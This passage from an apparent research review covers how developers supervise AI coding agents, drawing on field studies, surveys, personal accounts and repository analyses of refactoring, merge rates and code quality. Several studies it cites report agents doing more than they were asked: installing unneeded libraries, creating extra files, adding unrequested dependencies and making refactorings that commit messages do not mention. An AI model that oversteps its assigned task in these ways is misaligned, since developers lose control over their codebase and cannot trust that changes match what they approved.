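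Voria and colleagues classified only 152 of 8,726 explicit and actionable instructions as concerning architecture, although earlier research they cite found that about two-thirds of instruction files discuss it. Many files evidently describe a program's structure without giving agents definite rules about it. Such rules may be more useful than descriptions. Ghimire and Damian cite one study in which codebase overviews did not help agents, and another in which prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", helped most.

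*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that an instruction file contains nothing to confirm that the agent followed it. A developer who relies on the file alone may therefore discover a broken rule only by reading the diff, so some teams turn their rules into automatic checks.

### Rejecting dependencies and correcting by hand

Three of the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent drive the implementation. One was building a login system, another was improving a tutorial for a dashboard, and the third was debugging the interface of an object-detection program. They said what they wanted and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. The first two refused when the agent tried to install extra libraries, and the third used a debugger to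 fix faults in the agent's code.

Adding a library is an architectural decision, because the program then depends on code that other people maintain, and removing it later can be hard. Agents often make this decision unprompted. Eight of the 13 observed developers said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files or installing unneeded packages. A developer can refuse a library without reading the implementation, since the agent has to install it first. Internal dependencies are harder to catch. A call to the customer database, for example, needs no installation and may be one line in a long diff.

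These three developers kept some of the design decisions and checked the result, but they may have understood little of the code. Reading it might not have been enough to understand it. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they could not judge Go code. Another interviewee usually had to trust the model when working with an unfamiliar library.

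Developers do not have to delegate when a codebase is unfamiliar, however. One of Huang and colleagues' participants refactored such a codebase himself, using the agent to explain its architecture and draw diagrams so that he could work out where new features would fit. He made the design decisions, and he probably learned more about the code than he would have if the agent had done the refactoring.

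Nine of the observed developers worked within their expertise and had the agent write code, and all nine reviewed every change it made. When they disliked something, five asked the agent to revise it and four edited the code themselves. One of the five asked the agent because they wanted to keep everything in its context, while one of the four made the edits to avoid explaining it all again later. Survey respondents felt they had to modify agents' code about half the time, the midpoint of a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

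Developers can keep control of a module's internal structure by correcting the agent's code by hand. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that agents avoid reorganising existing code, even code they wrote themselves, and keep adding conditions to large blocks. The payment developer might find the wholesale rounding in such a block and move it into a separate function. Such corrections can also influence what the agent writes next. Two of the developers observed by Huang and colleagues edited code partly to show the agent what good code looked like.

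Some developers write code by hand to preserve their understanding. One Reddit user still codes the tricky architectural decisions by hand because this requires thinking through their effects on the whole system. Another occasionally rewrites a risky function without the agent "just to keep the map in my head". This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that plant operators take manual control briefly each shift. The practice may not be common among developers, though. Of the 1,114 remarks that Park and colleagues collected from a first batch of 30 threads, 366 were about review and only 40 were about manual fixes.

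### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

Huang and colleagues observed individuals working on one task at a time. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described whole teams working with agents for weeks. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people "have started to give up" on reading them. A second reported a backlog of pull requests because colleagues produced changes quickly but did not review them all. A third complained that reviewers now carry a burden that belongs to the code's author.

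These are individual remarks rather than measurements, and they come from people who use agents unusually heavily. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. But people who build coding agents have little reason to exaggerate the trouble agents cause. The accounts are also compatible with what Huang and colleagues observed, since a developer can control one change carefully while her team produces more code than it can read.

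Lyu and colleagues call the result comprehension debt, which is closely related to cognitive debt and which a team takes on knowingly. One interviewee described getting the code to run and moving on, then having "no way to begin" when they wanted to refactor it. At that point the team can no longer decide the architecture, because it doesn't know what the existing one is.

Some teams respond by handing the maintenance to agents as well and relying on tests to catch mistakes. Only 54% of survey respondents rated this effective. One interviewee proposed keeping the specifications and tests and having agents regenerate the code when needed. About 67% thought this would work. But the specification would have to contain every design decision the team cared about. If it did not ban the payment module from using the customer database, an agent could add that dependency in any new version, and the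 tests would still pass.

Other developers look for faster ways to review. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees reads the signatures (names, inputs and outputs) of all the functions before submitting a change, and questions any that seem unnecessary. This keeps the interface under the developer's control with little effort. In the payment example, reading the signatures would confirm that the module offers only charge and refund, but it could miss a database lookup inside one of them. Another interviewee asks the agent to draw how data flows through a large pull request, and checks whether the right components are connected. The diagram could well expose the lookup if the agent draws it correctly.

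## Surveys and first-person accounts of delegation

The four field studies covered 69 developers in person, most of them regular users of agents. Surveys reach far more people and give some idea of how common delegation is, but they rely on developers' own accounts of their work.

### How much code agents write

Between May and July 2026, JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* asked more than 15,000 professional developers to estimate how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they said that agents had generated about 47% of it, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI assistance and 27% with no AI.

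These shares add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges, such as 1–20%, and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used the midpoint of each. For example, someone whose agents wrote 90% of the code, with 5% in each of the other two categories, counts as 90 + 10.5 + 10.5 = 111%. If the three averages are scaled to total 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

Habits vary widely around these averages, however. JetBrains sorted respondents into three groups with similar habits:

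| Group | Share of developers | Code from agents | Code written with AI assistance | Code written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

About 22% of respondents had agents generate more than 80% of their code. That share was roughly a quarter among senior developers and lower among juniors, who more often wrote code themselves with AI assistance. It was 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and about 16% in Europe. The difference by seniority is partly reassuring, since the developers who delegate most have usually learned to program by hand, but it also recalls Bainbridge's worry about plants that depended on former manual operators.

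The share of code that agents write is a weak indicator of how much control developers keep. In the payment example, the agent writes nearly every line whether the developer guides it or delegates to it, so she would give JetBrains the same answer in both cases.

*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 31% of respondents used agents at work in 2025 and 59% did in late April 2026. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The April survey had 1,100 respondents, whereas the 2025 survey had more than 49,000, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Neither sample was random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) says that people choose to take part in the annual survey and hear of it mainly through the site itself. The share of respondents who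 used no AI of any kind also rose, from 14% to 21%. Some developers may have given up on AI, but the April survey may also have reached different people. The use of agents has almost certainly grown, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

In the April survey, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. A large minority therefore let agents work unattended at least some of the time.

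### When developers keep the work for themselves

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, all of whom use coding agents and half of whom use them daily. Of these developers, 59% said they leave the agent out when they could finish a task more quickly or easily on their own, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. These developers are applying something like the break-even rule.

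But 51% also kept tasks because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, neither of which is part of the rule. About half of these users therefore seem to know that they can lose something besides time by delegating, although the survey doesn't show how often they act on it.

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy respondents gave their agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% answered 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Yet 12% supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them plan independently. In a statistical model, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities accounted for 2.1%.

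Individual developers may still treat activities differently. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in which activities each developer trusts agents with. If one developer trusts agents with tests but not with plans, and another does the opposite, the two cancel out in the averages for each activity. But a team could infer little about how closely someone supervised a change from knowing that it was, say, a refactoring. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of a task, and that the tools may contribute, since many apply one permission setting to a whole session or project.

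The activity seemed to matter more when Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied how much autonomy 448 Microsoft developers would accept. They used five levels:

1. The AI has no role.
2. The AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. The AI does the work, but it takes effect only once the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
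5. The AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Of 1,535 responses about particular tasks, 74% were at autonomy level 3 or below, 10% were at level 4 and 16% were at level 5. The median was level 3 for development work, which includes refactoring, and level 2 for design and planning. The odds of accepting a higher level for design and planning were less than half those for development. One respondent warned that a misaligned design can derail a whole project. Respondents accepted more autonomy in testing and security checks.

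These results fit the field studies, in which developers were more willing to let an agent carry out a plan than make one. They are also closer to Wu and colleagues' findings than they first appear, because in both studies much depends on the individual developer. The factors Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including the type of work, together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%.

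Choudhuri and colleagues also found that developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let the AI produce the work at all. Those who identified with a task, because they enjoyed it or saw it as part of their craft, were less likely to give up the final decision. Developers were more willing to let the AI decide when a task was demanding. One who loved coding wrote that there was "simply too much work to do" to keep doing it. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that a developer under a deadline may hand over demanding work that builds the judgement supervision requires, along with work that is mere toil.

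The study is limited because it inferred each respondent's level and recorded wishes rather than practices. Respondents wrote a few words about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle, and three language models classified the answers. Human coders agreed closely with the classifications. The answers probably date from July 2025, because *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes a survey of 860 Microsoft developers that month, and Choudhuri and colleagues had 860 responses left before they removed those without a usable written answer.

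Level 3 also covers very different degrees of control, because a developer can approve the work after reading every diff or, like the payment developer who merges forty-three changed files, after reading a summary.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

An agent may ask while working for permission to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. Reviewing these requests is different from reviewing the code, because the actions can have effects that never appear in the diff.

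Suppose the agent has finished the payment module and asks to test it by running a script that charges a card. No one is charged if the script uses the card company's test account, but a real customer is charged if it uses the live one. The diff is the same either way, so even a perfect code review would miss the mistake. A developer who instead checked every command the agent ran could still miss that the module rounds tax incorrectly for wholesale customers.

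Reviewing a diff and answering a permission request also require different kinds of thinking. A diff describes a finished change, which a developer can reread, show to a colleague or leave until the next day. A permission request arrives in the middle of a task, before the action happens, so the developer has to predict its effects. Those effects may be irreversible, for example if the command deletes records from a remote database.

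Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference is not statistically significant, but the groups are small enough that careful code reviewers could still be considerably more careful than the others about approving actions, or somewhat less careful. The survey is therefore not good evidence that people who read code closely also read permission requests closely.

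The 61% includes anyone who often approves even one type of action without a close look, so it is not a rate of mistakes. The most common type was access to the internet or connected tools (36% of respondents). Only 21% often approved the reading of passwords and other sensitive files this way. It is also reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command at a glance. Wu and colleagues did not ask which commands respondents had allowed in advance, so they could not fully account for differences in how often agents ask for approval.

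Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not compensate with closer checks or extra safeguards, and they generally approved more actions without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents. People who approve many actions may see more go wrong. They may also rely on watching the agent and interrupting it, as 57% of all respondents said they do. Logs of real sessions are a better source on such habits than people's memories.

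However, watching an agent may be a poor safeguard against dangerous actions. Respondents who stepped in mostly did so because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason, and only 20% kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

Developers who read diffs were less likely than others to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because a diff gives people something concrete to look at, and they propose that agents show which files and resources an action would affect before asking for permission. When asked what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, 66% of respondents who gave a usable answer wanted more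 reliable work, and 59% wanted to be able to see, limit or undo what the agent does.

### What developers can report about themselves

Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People have little reason to admit this falsely, so the true share may well be higher. The 52% who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code may be too high a figure, because developers are supposed to review code carefully and each respondent decided what counted as careful.

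Even honest respondents cannot report what they failed to notice. If the payment developer reads the whole diff, overlooks the three deleted loops and merges the change, she can truthfully say that she reviewed it carefully and believes she understood it. A researcher would have to ask her how the module rounds tax, or give her a bug to fix, to find out whether she understood the change.

Statements about effort have a similar problem. In the same survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as understanding code they had not written, very or extremely demanding. Both can be true, since a shorter day of harder work may feel like a relief. But developers have misjudged their own speed with AI in controlled experiments, so the 83% figure measures perceived workload rather than time spent.

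Researchers who run online surveys now also have to exclude answers written by AI. Wu and colleagues paid six dollars for each valid response and kept only 203 of 583 submissions. One rejected submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They removed 251 submissions, by far the largest group, because the respondents finished suspiciously quickly, though some of them were probably honest. Since they surveyed only current users of agents, they also missed anyone who had tried agents and given up.

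### Four developers on what they lost and kept

Signed accounts provide details that survey percentages leave out, such as what a developer handed to an agent and what happened next. The people who publish them are not typical developers, and a striking story is more likely to find readers than an uneventful one. The accounts are therefore more useful for showing how developers can lose control than for estimating how often they do.

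In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes an extreme form of delegation. Malouf, a software engineer at a large technology company with more than a decade of experience, pastes much of the work into an agent, including colleagues' technical questions, and rewords its answers. Half for fun, Malouf took a coding test with a simple problem, which was to build a tree, a basic way of arranging data in branches, in the programming language Java. Malouf could have taught the solution, but got stuck almost immediately on writing the code and gave up.

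By this account, Malouf had lost the ability to write the code unaided but kept the "high-level architectural know-how". That would be enough to decide on a design but not to take over from the agent. The evidence for the lost skill is one abandoned test, with no earlier result for comparison, and an hour of practice might have restored much of it. Malouf did not test the architectural knowledge, so the claim that it survived is weaker still. Malouf also describes a "de-skilling epidemic" across the industry, which one person's experience cannot establish.

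The software engineer Addy Osmani worries more about people who never acquire such skills. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) attributes his judgement to thousands of small experiences, such as debugging failures and living with designs that looked good until they were used in a real system. An agent can finish a task without giving the developer any of this practice. A developer three years into their career may therefore receive plausible code before they can judge it.

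Osmani uses agents for complex 3D graphics, in which he is not an expert, and asks them to explain what they have just built and how the parts fit together. He believes he learns from delegating this work, but he does not describe testing whether he could now do it alone. He advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before prompting, predict what might fail, read the diffs and occasionally solve a problem by hand.

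Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, doubts that explanations are enough. Kalache used to keep LinkedIn's systems running and now works at Rootly, which makes tools for handling outages. He likes agents that fix routine failures while engineers sleep. But engineers also learned from those failures, at low risk, how their systems behave and break. He predicts that most outages will become shorter but complex ones will become much longer, because the engineers who take over will be out of practice.

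A company that relies mainly on average outage length could miss that its hardest outages are getting longer. Suppose it has 95 routine outages of 60 minutes and 5 hard ones of 240 minutes, for an average of 69 minutes. If agents cut the routine outages to 10 minutes but the hard ones double to 480, the average still falls by about half, to 33.5 minutes.

Kalache applies Bainbridge's argument to software and recommends the same remedy, regular hands-on work and simulator training. He doesn't report any outage that lasted longer because of the problem she describes, and his employer has a commercial interest in the remedy because it has partnered with a company that simulates outages. He does have relevant teaching experience. After an employer told him that graduates of the programming school he co-founded were weak at troubleshooting, he had students repair systems he had broken on purpose.

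The programmer Simon Willison has given up a different part of control, one that concerns the boundary of vibe coding. *The AI Inflection Point* (2026) credits that term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison uses it for building software without looking at the code. The person building it, who may not know how to program, tries the result and complains to the agent if it fails. Others use the term more loosely. Malouf, for example, applies it to professional engineers' work with agents in general.

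Willison considers vibe coding fine for personal tools, where a bug hurts only the tool's owner, and has a collection of more than 244 such tools. He calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people depend on, and instead practises what he calls agentic engineering, in which a professional uses agents but remains responsible for security, maintenance and speed. In May 2026, he realised that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even in this work. When he asks for standard code that fetches records from a database, he expects the agent to get it right, and so far it usually has.

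Willison feels guilty about not reading the code his agent writes, but he has an argument for it. When he managed engineers at larger companies, he didn't read the code of every service that other teams provided. He read the documentation, used the service and looked at the code only if something went wrong. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the other team had read its own code and could answer questions about it. If Willison doesn't read his agent's code, perhaps nobody has. He also acknowledges that an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

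Willison also warns of the "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time unread code turns out to be correct, it becomes easier to skip the next review. But agents' long run of success with standard code is little evidence that they will get unusual code right, such as a tax calculation with an exception for wholesale customers. Willison still has 25 years of experience, and he says agents let him take on more ambitious projects, but he has partly given up checking the code and has lost some of his understanding of it as a result.

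He also can no longer rely on a long history of changes, clear documentation and thorough tests as signs that someone took care over software he hasn't read. He can now produce all three in half an hour, and he says he cannot tell from looking whether the result is any good, even when the project is his own. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks. Daily use would catch many faults, but it would miss the rounding error in the payment module if no wholesale customer ordered during those two weeks.

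## Repository studies of refactoring and code quality

Researchers can use public repositories to check some of what developers say about their work with agents. Repositories show what an agent changed, whether someone merged the change and what happened to the code afterwards, but they rarely show whether the developer guided the agent or delegated to it, or how closely anyone read the diff.

### How researchers identify agents' changes

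Agents often leave a signature on their work. Devin, Cognition's autonomous agent, works from its own GitHub account. Codex starts its branch names with "codex/", and Claude Code names Claude as co-author in the commit message. Many studies start from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from 2025 that its compilers attributed to five agents, mostly through such signatures.

Developers can turn these signatures off or delete them. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsigned pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The project's maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted some code. To see whether software could settle such cases, the researchers collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the signatures and trained detectors to recognise the agents' commits. Only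 a third of the commits that the best detector flagged came from an agent. The size of the change and the length of the commit message were the most useful clues, and the code itself helped less. Messages were typically 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people.

Counts of agents' changes are therefore minimums, and the "human" changes that researchers use for comparison include some agent work. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled human in AIDev disclosed an agent's help. If agents' code differs from human code, this mixing makes the difference look smaller than it is.

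Detecting refactorings is easier, at least in Java. RefactoringMiner converts the code before and after a commit into syntax trees and matches their parts. This lets it distinguish renaming a method from deleting one and writing another. It recognises 103 types of refactoring with very few errors.

### What agents refactor

In the earlier study *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RefactoringMiner on 14,998 agent commits from 1,613 Java projects, after excluding coursework and tutorials. Codex made 89% of these commits and Claude Code less than 1%, so the results mostly describe Codex in 2025.

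About 39% of the commits contained at least one refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues count 3,907 of these, or 26% of all the commits, as intentional because their messages also matched a standard list of phrases developers use to announce refactoring. The true share is probably lower, because the list includes general words such as "add", "fix" and "change", so a commit called "Add search" that renames one variable would be counted.

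The remaining 1,882 commits with refactorings contained about ten each, and their messages matched nothing on even this generous list. A developer who relies on the message would not expect these changes. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found refactorings in 21% of 3,691 agent patches meant to resolve reported issues, but people also mix refactoring into such work, and did so more often than the agents.

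For the 3,907 commits they count as intentional, Horikawa and colleagues compared the agents' refactorings with earlier data on human developers:

| What the refactoring changes | Examples | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only signatures | Renaming a method, moving a class | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Signatures and the code inside | Extracting part of a method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Only the code inside | Renaming a variable, changing its type | 27.6% | 24.4% |

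Agents and people made a similar mix of refactorings. Horikawa and colleagues call any change to a signature "high-level", even renaming one method, so the term does not imply an architectural change. Agents' two most common refactorings were small edits, namely renaming a variable (7.6% of their refactorings, compared with 3.3% of people's) and changing a variable's type (6.8%, compared with 7.7%).

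Agents did make larger structural changes, but in few commits. Moving classes made up 5.3% of refactorings and occurred in only 136 of the 3,907 commits. Five of those commits contained about a third of all the moves, or roughly 110 classes each.

A language model classified each commit's motive from its message, its refactorings and the pull request's title. Maintainability was the motive for 52.5% of the agents' commits and readability for 28.1%. Removing duplicated code accounted for 1.1% and making code reusable for 4.6%, compared with 13.7% and 12.9% for people. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents tidy code locally and seldom pursue design goals.

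That comparison is shaky because the human figures come from an earlier survey of developers at Microsoft. "Maintainability" is also a broad category, involved in 8 of the 12 cases where two human annotators disagreed about a motive. When an agent merges two duplicated functions "to improve maintainability", a person might describe the same change as removing duplication.

The measured benefits were small. Refactorings that changed both signatures and the code inside shortened the affected class by a median of about 15 lines and made it slightly less complex. Changes to signatures alone had almost no effect. The median commit left the number of code smells, which are common signs of poor structure such as an overlong method, unchanged. Only a small minority of commits removed many smells.

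These metrics can miss real benefits, since a better variable name helps readers without changing any of them. They can also overstate benefits. When an agent splits a class, the original class shrinks, but some of its code moves to a new class, and Horikawa and colleagues did not add up the totals for whole projects. By this measure, the payment refactoring would count as an improvement in all forty files, even if the new module depended on the customer database.

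### Whether agents make architectural changes

RefactoringMiner would also miss the most important decision in the payment example, the new customer lookup, because it is not a refactoring. The tool would list the methods that the agent moved. The low share of moved and split classes therefore doesn't show that agents leave the architecture unchanged.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) suggests that agents often change a program's architecture when they fix performance problems. It examined 1,259 such fixes by agents and classified 46% as architectural, based on how each fix worked. The agents introduced new shared code about as often as they updated existing code to match a changed interface. An agent that has to make a program faster may decide to restructure it without being asked for a redesign.

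Some developers seem to be wary of architectural changes. In the three categories of project that accepted the fewest performance fixes, developers accepted 46% of Codex's architectural fixes and 62% of its more local ones. In three other categories, the rates were almost equal, at 86% and 85%.

In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) looked at the dependencies themselves. They compared 74 Java projects that had started to use agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of doing so, from six months before adoption to six months after. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. This removes lasting differences between projects and trends that affect them all. But it assumes the two groups would have developed alike without agents, which nobody can check directly.

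Larsen and Moghaddam counted four types of architectural smell, including packages (groups of classes) that depend on each other in a circle and components that too many others depend on. After adoption, the code grew by 12.8% relative to the comparison projects, while the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, though the data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but they warn against calling this an improvement, because the agents had added code rather than removed smells.

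This is fairly good evidence that agents did not quickly wreck the structure of established projects. However, the analysis failed for about a fifth of the monthly snapshots, and the projects lost entirely were concentrated among the largest. The method also does not measure whether the structure is what the developers wanted. If the payment module looks up customers and the developer never agreed to that dependency, the count of circular dependencies rises only if the customer code also depends on payments.

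Ghimire and Damian cite Konrad and colleagues, who argue that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. Pull request records give some idea of how much review takes place.

### Which pull requests developers accept

In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) calculated how many closed pull requests developers had merged in AIDev's more popular projects. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub Copilot includes an agent that opens pull requests.

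| Author | Closed pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| Human developers | 6,149 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |

The agents' combined rate is about 77%, but this figure is a poor guide to agents in general because Codex supplied two-thirds of the pull requests. The table also doesn't rank the agents by ability, because developers use different agents for different tasks. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found that narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than those that required a broad understanding of the project. In their sample of 489 Python projects, developers merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's. The rates stayed fairly stable as projects continued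 to use agents.

Developers merged 73.5% of the 438 agent pull requests studied in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), including some that introduced new quality or security warnings.

Nakashima and colleagues also read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each agent and 109 from people. In 68% of them, nobody gave a reason. The reasons given in the rest were often unrelated to the code. For example, the project had chosen another solution, or the pull request had been inactive. Inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's rejections, probably because Devin can automatically close its own inactive pull requests. Some developers only wanted to see what an agent would do.

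Reviewers named poor design as the reason for 0.9% of the agents' rejections and 5.5% of the human ones. These are only about five and six pull requests, too few to show that agents design better, and reviewers may also have closed badly designed agent work without explaining why. Only agents' pull requests were rejected for being too large, but there were just eight, and the sample contained five times as many agent rejections as human ones.

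Merging an agent's pull request is better evidence of quality when the decision is made by someone other than the developer who gave the agent the task. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks or likes). In 93% of them, the same developer gave the agent the task and merged the result. Only 22% of the pull requests had any review comments. A developer who merges alone may have read every line, but the merge doesn't show it. At Google, a colleague reviews nearly every change, so companies that require this may check agents' work more thoroughly than these open-source projects do.

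### Core and occasional contributors

Cynthia and colleagues also compared core developers with peripheral ones. They ranked developers by the share of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed, and classified roughly the top fifth as core. All 390 core and 1,311 peripheral developers had contributed before agents became widely available.

Core and peripheral developers typically had two agent pull requests each, but some peripheral developers had far more. Core developers used agents most often for tests and documentation, which made up 43% of their merged agent pull requests. Peripheral developers spread theirs almost evenly over tests, documentation, bug fixes and new features. This fits the surveys, in which developers gave agents more autonomy in testing than in design, though it may also reflect the work each group normally does.

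Core developers supervised agents somewhat more closely than peripheral developers did. On pull requests with comments, core developers typically wrote 3.6 comments, compared with 2.0 for peripheral developers, and they more often suggested a different solution. They also added their own commits to 28% of the agent pull requests they accepted, compared with 24% for peripheral developers. Both groups often refactored an agent's code when they changed it.

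The difference was clearer in automatic checks. Peripheral developers merged 19.1% of their agent pull requests without any automatic check having run, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Some projects may have had no checks to run. Even core developers merged only about half of their agent pull requests with every check passing.

People who know a project well are better placed to supervise an agent, and here they supervised slightly more than people who knew it less well. But in both groups, about three-quarters of merged pull requests went in without changes to the agent's work. That may be reasonable for a small documentation fix.

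### What happens to the code after merging

If agents' code were poor, developers might have to change it sooner than code written by people. Studies disagree on whether they do, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated why in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 projects, and analysed them in 88 ways.

Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to remain unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, Rahman and colleagues found a difference in only 3 of 22 analyses after accounting for the fact that a single commit can change hundreds of lines at once. That was no more than they found when they shuffled the labels at random. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses showed that Devin's code was changed sooner, but lines changed in the same commit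 are not independent.

Code that survives is not necessarily good. Developers may leave it alone because it works, or because they do not understand it well enough to modify it, like the team in Cognitect's account that became afraid to change anything. Rahman and colleagues also found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code, by every count they used. Some of these people may have used unlabelled agents, but in many cases a developer probably had to take over code an agent had written.

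Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones. They found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human changes or less often, and the differences were mostly insignificant. However, developers tend to give agents simpler tasks, and they had already rejected the pull requests they considered worst.

### Complexity after a project adopts agents

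*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects instead of single changes. It matched 806 projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began to receive pull requests from agents, mostly in spring and summer 2025. Of these projects, 401 had shown no earlier sign of AI code editors (IDEs) such as Cursor, and 117 had already used one.

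Both studies used difference-in-differences and the same two measures of quality. One was the number of warnings from a program that inspects code for likely faults without running it. The other was cognitive complexity, which counts branches and loops and gives more weight to nested ones.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor adopters | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
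|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The added warnings and complexity lasted for the rest of the six months that He and colleagues tracked. In projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, output was still higher after six months, and complexity had risen by almost half by the fifth month.

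The study by Agarwal and colleagues estimates the added effect of agents in projects with and without earlier use of AI editors. It does not directly compare editors with autonomous agents, although its title suggests that it does. The evidence is weaker for projects that had used an editor, because it rests on only 73 comparison projects. Complexity in the projects that had used an editor was also elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so agents cannot have caused all of the increase.

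Much of the rise in complexity comes from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of the codebase and the pace of work, Cursor adopters still had about 9% more complexity than expected, but the effect on warnings vanished. Developers writing the same amount of code by hand might therefore have collected about as many warnings, though somebody still has to maintain the larger codebase.

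He et al. also estimated that complexity slows later work, which would offset part of the early gain, as in Cunningham's debt metaphor. But in their model, complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain, and it rose far less. They suspect that many developers lost interest in Cursor after the initial excitement. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration file.

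These estimates describe the tools of 2024 and 2025 in public projects, and half of the Cursor adopters had three contributors or fewer. A configuration file shows only that someone set up Cursor, not how much anyone used it. He and colleagues therefore looked separately at projects where the people who edited the file had made at least 80% of the commits. Warnings and complexity increased more in those projects, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases.

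These increases may also be consistent with the stable number of architectural smells. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them, although nobody has tested this. Researchers developed the complexity scores for human code, so the scores may not indicate how hard agents' code is to work on.

### Whether agents' code is harder to extend

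A more direct test is to have someone build on the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method called CodeThread, in which agents extend both human and agent code. In other controlled experiments, people extended the code.

Patel and colleagues started from coding benchmarks, which are collections of real issues from software projects with tests that show whether a solution works. For each issue, they deleted the code inside the functions that the solution would involve, leaving only the signatures, and had an agent rewrite it. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the existing behaviour and did not already solve the issue. The agent then tried to solve the issue twice, once starting from the original human code and once from its own version.

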